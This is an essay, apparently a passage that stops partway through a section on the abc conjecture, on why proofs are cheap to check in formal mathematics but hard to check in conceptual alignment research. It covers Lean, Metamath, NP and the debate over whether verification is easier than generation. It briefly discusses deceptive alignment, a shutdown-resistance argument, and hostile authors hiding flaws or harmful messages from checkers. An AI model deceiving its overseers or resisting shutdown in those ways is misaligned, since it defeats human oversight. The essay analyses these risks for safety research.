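# Why Checking Is Cheap in Mathematics but Not in Conceptual Theory

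## Checking a claim in mathematics and in conceptual theory

Verification means deciding whether a given answer or argument is right, and generation means finding one. Verification is far harder in some subjects than in others. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written as 17 million lines of computer code, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are spread out. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, an argument about whether a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small one with excellent lives, fits on a page, but philosophers have disputed it since he published it in 1984.

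Neither length nor the readers' understanding explains the difference. The people who certified the long proof did so while still looking forward to work that would explain its new ideas. Parfit's readers can follow every step of his argument and still disagree about what to conclude.

### Formal proof

A formal system consists of a fixed language, a list of axioms and a list of rules. An axiom is a sentence that anyone may write down without argument. A rule allows a new sentence to be added based on the written form of earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. The last sentence is the statement being proved.

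A small case shows the working. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). Take two axioms for addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m). Allow two rules: put any number in place of a letter in an axiom, and swap equals for equals. A proof that 1 + 1 = 2 then has three lines:

1. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0), from the second axiom, with S(0) for n and 0 for m.
2. S(0) + 0 = S(0), from the first axiom, with S(0) for n.
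3. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)), from line 1, after swapping S(0) + 0 for S(0) as line 2 permits.

Someone who had never heard of addition could check line 3 by comparing symbols. The check is local, meaning that it involves only line 3, the rule it cites and the two earlier lines it uses. A longer proof needs more local checks, but each is still a comparison of symbols.

A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs formally so that a machine can check them. Alpöge used one called Lean. Lean accepts a proof only after its kernel, a small trusted component, has checked it, as Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's large shared library of definitions and proved theorems, and human experts review additions to it.

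Mathematicians use the word "theorem" loosely, sometimes for a claim and sometimes for its proof. Lean keeps the two separate. According to Xena's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Lean will accept a false statement as properly formed, though no proof of it will pass. Because of this separation, the contents of a proof are in theory irrelevant once the statement is right, and only the proof's existence matters, as the programmer Adam Langley points out in *We have proof automation now* (2026). Langley allows two exceptions. People have to repair a proof about software when the software changes, so they care how the proof is built, and a sufficiently complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory.

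Finding a proof can still take a lot of work. Langley cites seL4, a small operating system whose developers proved facts about its code. They spent about ten times as long on proving as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 times as many lines of proof as of program. Formal proof is attractive when the author is a machine nobody has grounds to trust, because checking a proof takes much less work than producing one.

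### Alignment theory and conceptual research

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a model, probe it and measure what it does. Alignment theory instead relies on reasoning, usually about idealized agents that choose among options based on their beliefs and a goal. For example, theorists ask what goals a training process is likely to produce, or whether an agent with a given goal would let people correct it or switch it off.

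The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They can judge some work largely by a single number, such as a language model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they can use repeated experiments or formal methods. In conceptual research, none of these helps much. Evaluators think about the work, argue about it and form a view, but no later result shows whether that view was right. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and certain kinds of political debate. Conceptual alignment research is the part of alignment research that people have to evaluate in this way.

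The definition depends on the tools available for evaluating research, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's work on relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it falls outside the class because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. The tools must also be available when people decide whether to rely on the research. A forecast for 2040 has a true answer, but nobody can consult it in time to make that decision. A question can leave the class as researchers become better able to test it. Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later, began as a theoretical worry, and Carlsmith notes that hypotheses about it became easier to test as AI capabilities advanced.

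Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include threat models, overall safety strategies, early proposals for supervising very capable systems, and attempts to formalize agency, which means defining mathematically what makes something an agent. A paper that formalizes agency can contain theorems, and a mathematician can check them like any others. But the proofs do not show whether the definition captures the thing that people were worried about.

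Other researchers make similar distinctions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses "conceptual reasoning" for reasoning about questions where evidence is limited and no answer can be verified in practice, so one has to rely heavily on argument. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, from fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can recognize a picture of a bus, even though it is difficult to specify what makes something one. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

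A conceptual argument is one whose force depends on contestable premises or on what its terms should mean, and which neither proof nor experiment settles. People can still often tell whether such an argument is good. Carlsmith observes that philosophers agree reasonably well on which work is top quality, but much less on the answers. A reader can therefore recognize an essay as excellent without having verified its conclusion.

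### Five features that make checking cheap

When experiments can't test a claim, readers have to judge it by its argument. Five features can make an argument easy to check, and the best formal proofs have all five.

- A fixed language. Every term keeps one meaning from the first line to the last, for every reader. In Lean the symbol ℕ always stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, as Xena points out, although many mathematicians start counting from 1.
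- Steps that allow a local check. A reader can test each step without holding the whole argument in mind, and several readers can divide the work. Line 3 of the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 depends on two earlier lines and one rule.
- Premises that the parties agree on, or that the author states openly as hypotheses. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's proof depends on just three standard axioms. An unproved premise does no harm if it is in plain view: for decades number theorists published theorems that began "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and readers could accept those theorems without believing the hypothesis.
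- A statement far shorter than its proof. Human attention can then go to the statement while a machine takes the rest. Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis takes up two lines, and the code that proves it fills 175,187 files.
- Errors that all parties concede once someone has shown them. A dispute then comes to an end. After OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, a sign error led to the retraction of three of them.

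Outside mathematics, a checker might face an argument of the kind alignment theorists discuss, such as that a capable AI system will resist shutdown because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. The checker has to ask what "goal" means for a trained neural network, and whether the argument uses the word in one sense throughout. The step from "cannot reach its goal" to "will resist" needs further premises, including that the system plans ahead and knows that people can switch it off. If the argument's author adds these as hypotheses, the checker then has to ask which real systems satisfy them. The argument is hardly longer than its conclusion, so there is no long proof that a machine could check for the reader. And if an experimenter produced a capable system that did not resist shutdown, some defenders of the claim might give it up, while others might answer that the system was not capable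 in the relevant sense.

These features come in degrees, and an argument can have some without the others. A journal proof usually starts from premises its readers share, but it uses ordinary prose and skips steps. A philosopher can number the premises of an argument and make every inference valid, and readers may still disagree about the meaning of one word. Lean users face a similar difficulty, because a short statement may rest on long definitions. Xena reports that, in mid-November 2026, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib supplies. Until someone reads those lines or trusts whoever wrote them, a proof of the statement would tell us little about the conjecture.

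### Why the question matters now

AI systems write research faster than people can read it. About 45 percent of the 722 papers in OpenAI's release came with some Lean code. That code is useful evidence only after someone has confirmed, among other things, that it compiles and that its formal statement matches the claim in the paper. A few weeks after the release, many of the papers had yet to go through the full set of checks. Xena gives no reason to expect failures. The checks take time, and sometimes very large computers, even when the method is known.

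The method for checking a claim is less settled outside mathematics. Sean Bresnahan's *LLMs and the work of science* (2026) discusses an essay by Anna Wexler about journals that now receive manuscripts whose fluent prose can hide weak reasoning or inadequate evidence. Reviewers need time to find these flaws, but they are overwhelmed, and some have begun using AI for their assessments. Bresnahan shares the concern but doubts that publication was ever a good sign of quality, and thinks AI involvement by itself is very weak evidence about whether research is good.

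The imbalance could become extreme in work on AI risk. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models can do such work at the level of human experts, AI and its users might produce far more than people do unaided. They also point out that training depends heavily on reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, finds the same difficulty in alignment research. Africa argues that AI is rapidly automating technical execution, and that the bottleneck is the judgement needed to turn a vague worry into a precise question and to tell whether the question captures the worry. Writing in March 2026, Africa thought it unlikely that AI could replace human judgement in these tasks within 18 months.

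Many sciences can manage with weak checking at first because later work exposes the mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century, but gave it up after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Developers who want to make AI more capable can find mistakes much sooner by training a model, scoring it on a benchmark and adjusting. Alignment researchers cannot safely put a system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They study substitutes instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about, which is itself a fuzzy task. Carlsmith, who wants AI to take over much of alignment research if this can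 be done safely, points out that developers can start another training run after one fails, but might not get a second attempt after a critical flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe.

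## What logic and complexity theory say about the cost of checking

### A proof checked line by line

Few people doubt that "if A then A" (written A → A) is true for any statement A, but in a formal system it still needs a proof. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem idALT*, a page in an online library of machine-checked proofs, gives a five-line proof and lists four logic textbooks whose proofs match it step for step.

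The proof uses two axiom schemes, which are patterns that become axioms when someone puts sentences in place of the letters:

- Scheme 1: P → (Q → P)
- Scheme 2: (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))

The only rule is modus ponens: from a sentence X and a sentence X → Y, one may write down Y. A reader who distrusts the schemes can test them. In this logic an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. For scheme 1 to be false, P would have to be true and Q → P false, but Q → P is false only when P is false. A similar check works for scheme 2. The proof then runs:

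1. A → (A → A), from scheme 1.
2. A → ((A → A) → A), from scheme 1.
3. (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)), from scheme 2.
4. (A → (A → A)) → (A → A), from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.
5. A → A, from lines 1 and 4 by modus ponens.

Line 1 is scheme 1 with A for both P and Q, and line 2 is scheme 1 with A for P and (A → A) for Q. Line 3 is scheme 2 with A for P, (A → A) for Q and A for R. A reader can check each of these lines by making the substitutions and comparing the symbols. Line 4 cites lines 2 and 3. Modus ponens allows it because line 3 consists of line 2, an arrow and line 4. Line 5 follows from lines 1 and 4 in the same way, because line 4 consists of line 1, an arrow and A → A, which is line 5.

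Suppose the author shortens the end of line 4 by mistake and writes (A → (A → A)) → A. Line 5 then becomes A. Since A can be any sentence, the author seems to have proved everything. Line 5 passes the check, because A follows by modus ponens from lines 1 and 4. Line 4 fails, because lines 2 and 3 yield a sentence ending in A → A, not A. The checker therefore finds the error on the line where the author made it, without having to notice that the conclusion is absurd.

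### Why checking scales and searching does not

A program checks each line of a proof by comparing it with a scheme or with two earlier lines. If the proof has n lines of at most m symbols each, checking a line takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to m, and checking the whole proof takes time roughly proportional to n times m. This assumes that each line names the earlier lines it uses. Otherwise the program has to try pairs of earlier lines, which is slower but still predictable. Checking time is less regular in Lean than in this small system, because a single step may require the kernel to do a long computation.

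Proofs in this style are longer than ordinary ones. A mathematician would prove A → A by supposing A and then repeating it. A mechanical procedure can rewrite such a proof to use only the two schemes and modus ponens. It turns each ordinary line into at most three lines and replaces the supposition with the five-line proof above. The author's computer can do this, and the checker then gets steps that need no interpretation.

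Finding a proof is a different task from checking one. Someone working backwards from the goal, A → A, could get it by modus ponens from X and X → (A → A) for any sentence X, and nothing in the goal shows which X to try. The proof above uses A → (A → A) as X, which is longer than the goal, and Metamath Proof Explorer notes that the second A in that formula could be any other sentence.

A program could search for a proof by checking every string of symbols in order of length. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10ᴸ strings of length L, so making the strings one symbol longer multiplies the work by ten. The program will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will run forever unless it has some way to determine when to stop.

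In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no such way exists in general. Turing's argument concerns the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always decide this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. If it does, D loops forever, and if it doesn't, D stops. Run on its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

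Because no program can solve the halting problem, no program can decide which statements are provable in a formal system that can describe the running of programs and proves nothing false about them. Such a system can prove that a program stops only if it does stop, and in that case one can turn a step-by-step record of the run into a proof. A method for deciding which statements are provable would therefore also decide which programs stop. Some simpler systems are exceptions. In ordinary propositional logic, whose sentences use only connectives such as "if", "and" and "not", a program can decide whether a sentence is provable by trying every combination of true and false.

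For the richer systems it also follows that no computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of a statement's shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide whether a statement is provable by trying every string up to that limit. So a proof may still exist however long a search has failed to find one.

### Short certificates and the class NP

Complexity theory studies problems that a computer can solve in principle, and how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. Theorists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

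The class NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a program can check in polynomial time. The program takes an input and a proposed certificate. If the right answer for that input is yes, the program accepts some certificate whose length is at most a fixed power of the input's length. If the right answer is no, it accepts none.

John D. Cook gives several examples of certificates in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Recovering two 1000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Proving that a large number is prime can take a great deal of computing, but the program can then issue a certificate that others can check quickly. Some optimization problems also have certificates showing that an answer is the best possible, so a phone can check what a powerful computer found.

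The definition of NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers. Cook points out that it is usually harder to show that a problem has no solution than to show that it has one, because it is hard to know whether one has looked hard enough. Some "no" answers also have certificates. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, multiples of them can always be added together to produce a contradiction, such as 2 ≤ 1.

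Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most L symbols is one of the hardest problems in NP. It is in NP because the proof itself is the certificate, and theorists write L as a row of L marks so that polynomial time is enough to read the whole proof. Any other problem in NP, such as whether a huge Sudoku grid has a solution, can be translated into this one. If the grid has a solution, a fairly short formal proof can state the solution and write out every step of checking it. If the grid has no solution, a system that proves only truths contains no proof that it has one. A fast method for deciding whether short proofs exist would therefore also answer the question about the grid, and the same is true for every problem in NP. Theorists call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete.

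Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. If they were the same, and the method for solving NP problems were fast in practice, finding a proof of manageable length would take little more work than checking one. But NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, so it does not prevent people or AI systems from finding many long proofs, and checking those proofs is still routine.

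### A small checker and a fallible reader

Because checking a proof is so much simpler than finding one, users of a proof assistant don't have to trust all of it. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it writes out each finished proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Bugs outside that checker may waste the user's time, but they cannot make a sound checker accept a false theorem. The criterion is named after N. G. de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began Automath, an early proof-checking project, in the late 1960s.

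In *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare Lean's proof-checking kernel to the verifier in cryptography, which examines certificates from someone it has no reason to trust. They put the standard kernel at about 8,000 lines of code. At the time, Mathlib held more than 266,000 theorems.

One of Freer and Subramanian's examples is a theorem about a very simple cipher. The message and the key are each a single bit, true or false, and the encrypted message is true if they differ and false if they are the same. The theorem is that encrypting twice with the same key gives back the original message. The proof as written is a single line, which tells Lean to split the problem by the values of the message and the key and then compute. Lean's automation expands this line into a full proof covering all four cases, and the kernel checks the result. Freer and Subramanian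 conclude that the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and unreliable, and can even be done by a language model, as long as the kernel accepts the result.

A person reading a long proof is likely to misjudge at least one step, even if they are right about each step 99 percent of the time. If the proof has 100 steps and the reader's errors are independent, the probability of judging every step correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. To do equally well on 1,000 steps, the reader would need to be right 99.9 percent of the time on each. A short argument with difficult steps can be just as hard to check. A reader who is right 90 percent of the time on each of ten steps has about a 35 percent chance of judging them all correctly.

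The 37 percent is the chance that the reader judges every step correctly, which is different from the chance that the proof is right. If exactly one step is bad, the reader has a 99 percent chance of catching it. But if the whole proof is correct, the reader has a 63 percent chance of objecting to at least one good step. This does limited harm when checks are local, since others can recheck that step.

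A second reader helps if the two err independently and always settle their disagreements correctly. Both would then misjudge a given step only one time in 10,000, and the chance of getting all 100 steps right would rise to 99 percent. In practice, readers with the same training may find the same bad step convincing, and an author who wants to deceive them will choose such a step. A kernel can have bugs, but it does not become less reliable as the proof gets longer.

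### Is verification easier than generation?

AI researchers often extend these results into the slogan that verifying is easier than generating. The alignment researcher Jan Leike relies on it in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding every bug in a large program, but if a second AI model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily tell whether it is real. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. If the slogan held for research in general, people could hand alignment research over to AI systems and check the results.

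In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth (2022) objected that the claim that verification is easier than generation comes from a biased sample of problems. NP contains, by definition, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. So even if P and NP differ, that shows only that generation can be harder than verification among problems where verification is easy. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can determine for every program whether it halts.

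Several commenters answered that the checker need not accept every program. One compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes very precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the customer can simply ask for a taller pile. Likewise, a customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose halting is in doubt. Programs without loops or recursion plainly halt and are trivial to write.

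Researchers at CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, gave a similar answer when a paper used the halting problem to argue that people could not contain a superintelligent machine. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* accepts that no procedure can predict the consequences of every piece of code. But programmers routinely predict some consequences of a particular piece, and they can write code that is easier to verify.

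Another reply was that the counterexample leaves out the certificate, which in complexity theory is a proof that comes with the answer and that the verifier checks. The author in Wentworth's example supplies a program with no proof that it halts. The same reply deals with a better counterexample from the comments, a semiprime, which is the product of two primes. Semiprimes are easy to make, but recognizing a large one from the number alone apparently requires factoring it. The author already knows the factors, though, and can supply them, which makes the check easy.

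These replies preserve the slogan by changing the task. The customer now asks for an answer with reasons the customer can check. It is sensible to ask this of a mathematician or a programmer, though it may require more work from the author, and the customer will reject some good answers because their authors cannot supply the reasons.

It also depends on the customer knowing when to ask. Wentworth pointed out in the comments that a hostile author will look for answers that seem fine to the checker, who then has no reason to send them back. Wentworth added that reviewing a paper looks easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful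 chance of catching fraud.

The discussion then turned to flaws that somebody else has found. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program is secure, because an attacker can hide a weakness anywhere in it. Confirming a correct report of a weakness is usually easy, and proposals to have AI systems debate each other build on this. Wentworth answered that people would tend not to notice the cases where confirmation is hard, so the lack of known cases was very weak evidence. But in software, someone who claims to have found a weakness can demonstrate it by attacking the system, which is an independent test. The commenter who made this point had also looked at results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is decent evidence about code, where a demonstration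 shows that a weakness is real, but it does not show that people can recognize a bad premise in a philosophical argument equally well.

Another commenter objected that confirming flaws one at a time also leaves open whether any remain. As with NP problems, a claim can have an easily checked certificate while its negation has none. The claim that a plan contains a hidden harmful message has an obvious certificate, the message and the way to read it, but the claim that the plan contains no such message may have none, even if it is true. A formal proof can sometimes supply one, but only after someone has defined what counts as a harmful message.

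Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) uses ordinary purchases to dispute the view, which Wentworth attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth expects that close research into almost any household object, such as a keyboard or a chair, would reveal faults that the buyer had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen makes the neck sore hours later, and finding the cause takes some investigation. One commenter replied that such cases show only that verification is hard, and that it can still be easier than generation, as trying out a chair is easier than building one.

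Wentworth answered that if people's survival depends on a property of an AI system that is hard to verify, they cannot safely outsource the work of aligning the system, however many other properties they can check. The commenter's point about relative effort still bears on whether delegation saves work. But Wentworth has the better argument about whether to rely on the result, because a check can take far less effort than the work it examines and still miss what matters.

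### Tasks with no written test

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* describes a shopper who wants the refrigerator that is best by their long-term values. To put this problem in NP, someone would have to write a program that accepts a refrigerator exactly when it is the best one. The shopper does not know how to write this program. Even a perfect simulation of the shopper's brain would not be enough, because what people say they value and what they choose both differ from what they value in the long term. The commenter concludes that the problem is "decidedly not in NP", and that most real-world problems are like it.

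Another commenter accepted that the shopper cannot easily verify a choice but rejected this explanation. Complexity theorists use "problem" for a precisely stated computational task. Counting the ways to make a logical formula true is such a task. It is probably outside NP, but we can easily describe a very slow program that does it by trying every combination and counting the successes. Nobody can describe a program, even a slow one, that would choose the right refrigerator. If somebody could write down a quickly computable function that scored each refrigerator correctly, the problem would be easy, because one could score every model and pick the highest.

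This second diagnosis is right. P, NP and undecidability classify problems that someone has already stated exactly. Theorems about them therefore give no reason to think that choosing a refrigerator is hard in the way that factoring is, or that checking the choice is easier than making it. More computing power would not help, because the shopper has no test to run.

Part of a task may have an exact test while the rest has none. A customer who hires a contractor to write software can run the program on examples, but a full formal description of what it should do may take as much work to write as the program itself. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper about training AI systems to write code, claims that any verifier people can build is only a stand-in for what they intend. It adds that the old intuition that checking is easier than producing is being reversed for today's coding agents,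 since producing complex solutions is no longer difficult and checking them reliably is now harder.

In a variant from the comment about the refrigerator, an AI gives the shopper a mathematical proof that one model best fits the shopper's long-term values. If the AI wrote the proof formally, a kernel could check every line. But the proof would have to start from assumptions about what the shopper values, and the shopper does not understand those values well enough to tell right assumptions from wrong ones.

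## How people check proofs without machines

Mathematicians write most journal proofs in ordinary prose and formulas for people who know the field. Those readers have to decide, without proof-checking software, whether the argument works. This can take years, and in one prominent case mathematicians still have not agreed after 14 years.

### Reading an informal proof

A proof in a journal leaves out most of its steps. The author might write that a function has a largest value "by compactness". The reader has to recall the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a largest value, and check that this function and set meet its conditions. An expert does this in seconds, but a reader from another field may need an afternoon. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) lists such differences in competence among the reasons mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid.

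Journals ask referees, usually experts in the field, to examine a paper before publication. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on a blog about complexity theory, points out that a referee has to decide subjectively whether a proof is detailed enough to count as one. Mathematicians also usually still count an argument as a proof if its errors are minor and fixable. Greiffenhagen notes in a study of peer review in mathematics that publication is often only the first step towards acceptance. Mathematicians come to accept a result when it holds up over time and others use it.

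In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof on paper gives little assurance by itself. Mathematicians become confident in it later, as they read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use the theorem in other work, where a false theorem would eventually cause trouble. The three used this social process to argue against program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. They described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. Opinion moved towards the Americans only when a third group proved the American result in a different way.

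De Millo, Lipton and Perlis now seem wrong to have concluded that people could never have this kind of confidence in proofs about programs, which they thought were too long and dull for anyone to want to read. They assumed that people have to read a proof for it to count, but a proof assistant's kernel checks dull proofs as reliably as interesting ones. Their description of how mathematicians come to trust one another's theorems seems more accurate.

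The topologist William Thurston gave a similar description, but put more weight on understanding. He wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that results are reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about the ideas, and much less because they check arguments formally. Someone who knows how the objects in a field behave may sense that a claim is wrong before finding the error. His example was Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its high-level ideas convinced experts that it was basically correct long before they could check the details. They were right about the theorem and the main ideas, but the proof they first believed was incomplete. A referee's questions in 1993 led Wiles to a serious gap, which he and Richard Taylor did not get around until September 1994.

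Defenders of formal proof can agree that this is how mathematicians form beliefs and still deny that acceptance makes a proof correct. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote Jeremy Avigad's version of this position. On Avigad's account, someone can turn any correct ordinary proof into a formal one with enough work, whether or not its readers think of it in those terms. Jody Azzouni adds that mathematicians agree so well about which proofs are right because they are responding to the same fact, that a formal proof exists.

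Thomas Hales (2026) defends formal proof on practical grounds in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. He cares most that mathematics is consistent and is a uniquely reliable support for science and civilization. People who check proofs can be influenced by things unrelated to the argument. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, researchers interviewed nine mathematicians about six arguments and varied whether the supposed author was a colleague or an undergraduate. The supposed author affected how the mathematicians evaluated identical arguments. Some of this is reasonable, since a reader may trust a colleague to know how to fill a gap, but the argument has the same gap whoever wrote it.

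### How far mathematicians agree about validity

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. When the researchers gave those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds.

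This last result suggests that careless reading does not fully explain the disagreement. If people had accepted the proof because they overlooked a flaw, many should have changed their answer when they learned of it. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. The study used only one argument, though, so it shows that such splits occur but not how common they are.

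Other experiments suggest that disagreements about validity are uncommon for ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as atypical and knew that colleagues might judge them differently. There was strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and undergraduates as they read arguments. Every mathematician rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, while undergraduates did so only about half the time. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on arguments whose validity was debatable.

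Mathematicians learn to recognize plain errors in short proofs and become good at it. They agree less about how much a proof may leave out or what methods it may use. A formal system removes that disagreement by listing the permitted steps in advance.

### Euler's polyhedron formula

In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed a pattern in polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos told the later history of the formula as a classroom conversation, with the real mathematicians in the footnotes. The class starts from a proof that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1813:

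1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat, as if it were made of rubber. There is now one face fewer, so it remains to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The total again stays the same.
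4. One triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

Several solids do not satisfy the formula, even though the argument looks complete. A cube with a smaller cubical hollow inside it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as an ordinary cube, so the total is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. For a square picture frame with mitred corners, the total is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. For two triangular pyramids that touch at one corner, it is 7 − 12 + 8 = 3.

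Some mathematicians replied that these were not polyhedra and offered narrower definitions to exclude them, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Others limited the theorem to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. The formula is true for all of these, but the limit also excluded many dented solids for which it is true. Lakatos preferred to look for the step of the proof that the counterexample breaks. The picture frame breaks step 1, because it cannot be stretched flat after one face is removed. The theorem should therefore be about polyhedra that can be flattened this way. Step 3 also has a hidden condition, since removing a triangle from the middle takes away a face but no edges.

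Topologists later found a formula that also covers the picture frame. If the surface of a solid is in one piece and has g holes through it, then V − E + F = 2 − 2g, provided that each face is a simple patch with no hole in it. The frame has one hole, so the formula correctly gives a total of 0.

The missing feature was a fixed language. Everyone could agree on the number of corners, edges and faces in the frame, but they disagreed about whether it was a polyhedron. With a definition fixed in advance, a kernel could have checked Cauchy's steps, but mathematicians would still have had to choose the definition themselves. Lakatos arranged the history to suit this philosophical point, and the actual exchanges were less orderly, but the counterexamples are real and changed what the theorem was about.

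### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement fills about 74 percent of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which he had worked on with a doctoral student, Samuel Ferguson. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and a lot of computer code and data. The text reduced the problem from infinitely many arrangements to a finite but very large set of calculations, which the programs carried out.

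The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees would not be able to certify it later either, because they had run out of energy. The journal published a version of the proof in 2005.

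Nobody disputed the definitions or the premises, and the conjecture takes one sentence to state. But the referees could not check individual calculations themselves and had to trust a program. A mistake in the code could affect thousands of results, and running the program again would repeat it.

In 2003, Hales started a project to write out the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check. He and more than 20 collaborators finished it in 2014, after about 20 work-years. They used a reorganized version of the argument and published a list of errors in the original, none of which was fatal. Checking the inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. Anyone with the machines can now repeat the check without first understanding how spheres pack, but only because specialists spent years preparing the proof.

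### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. Let r be the product of all the primes that divide a, b or c, counting each prime once. Usually r is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, r is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. An exception is 3 + 125 = 128, where r is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. According to the conjecture, large exceptions are rare. For any exponent greater than 1, such as 1.01, c is larger than r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

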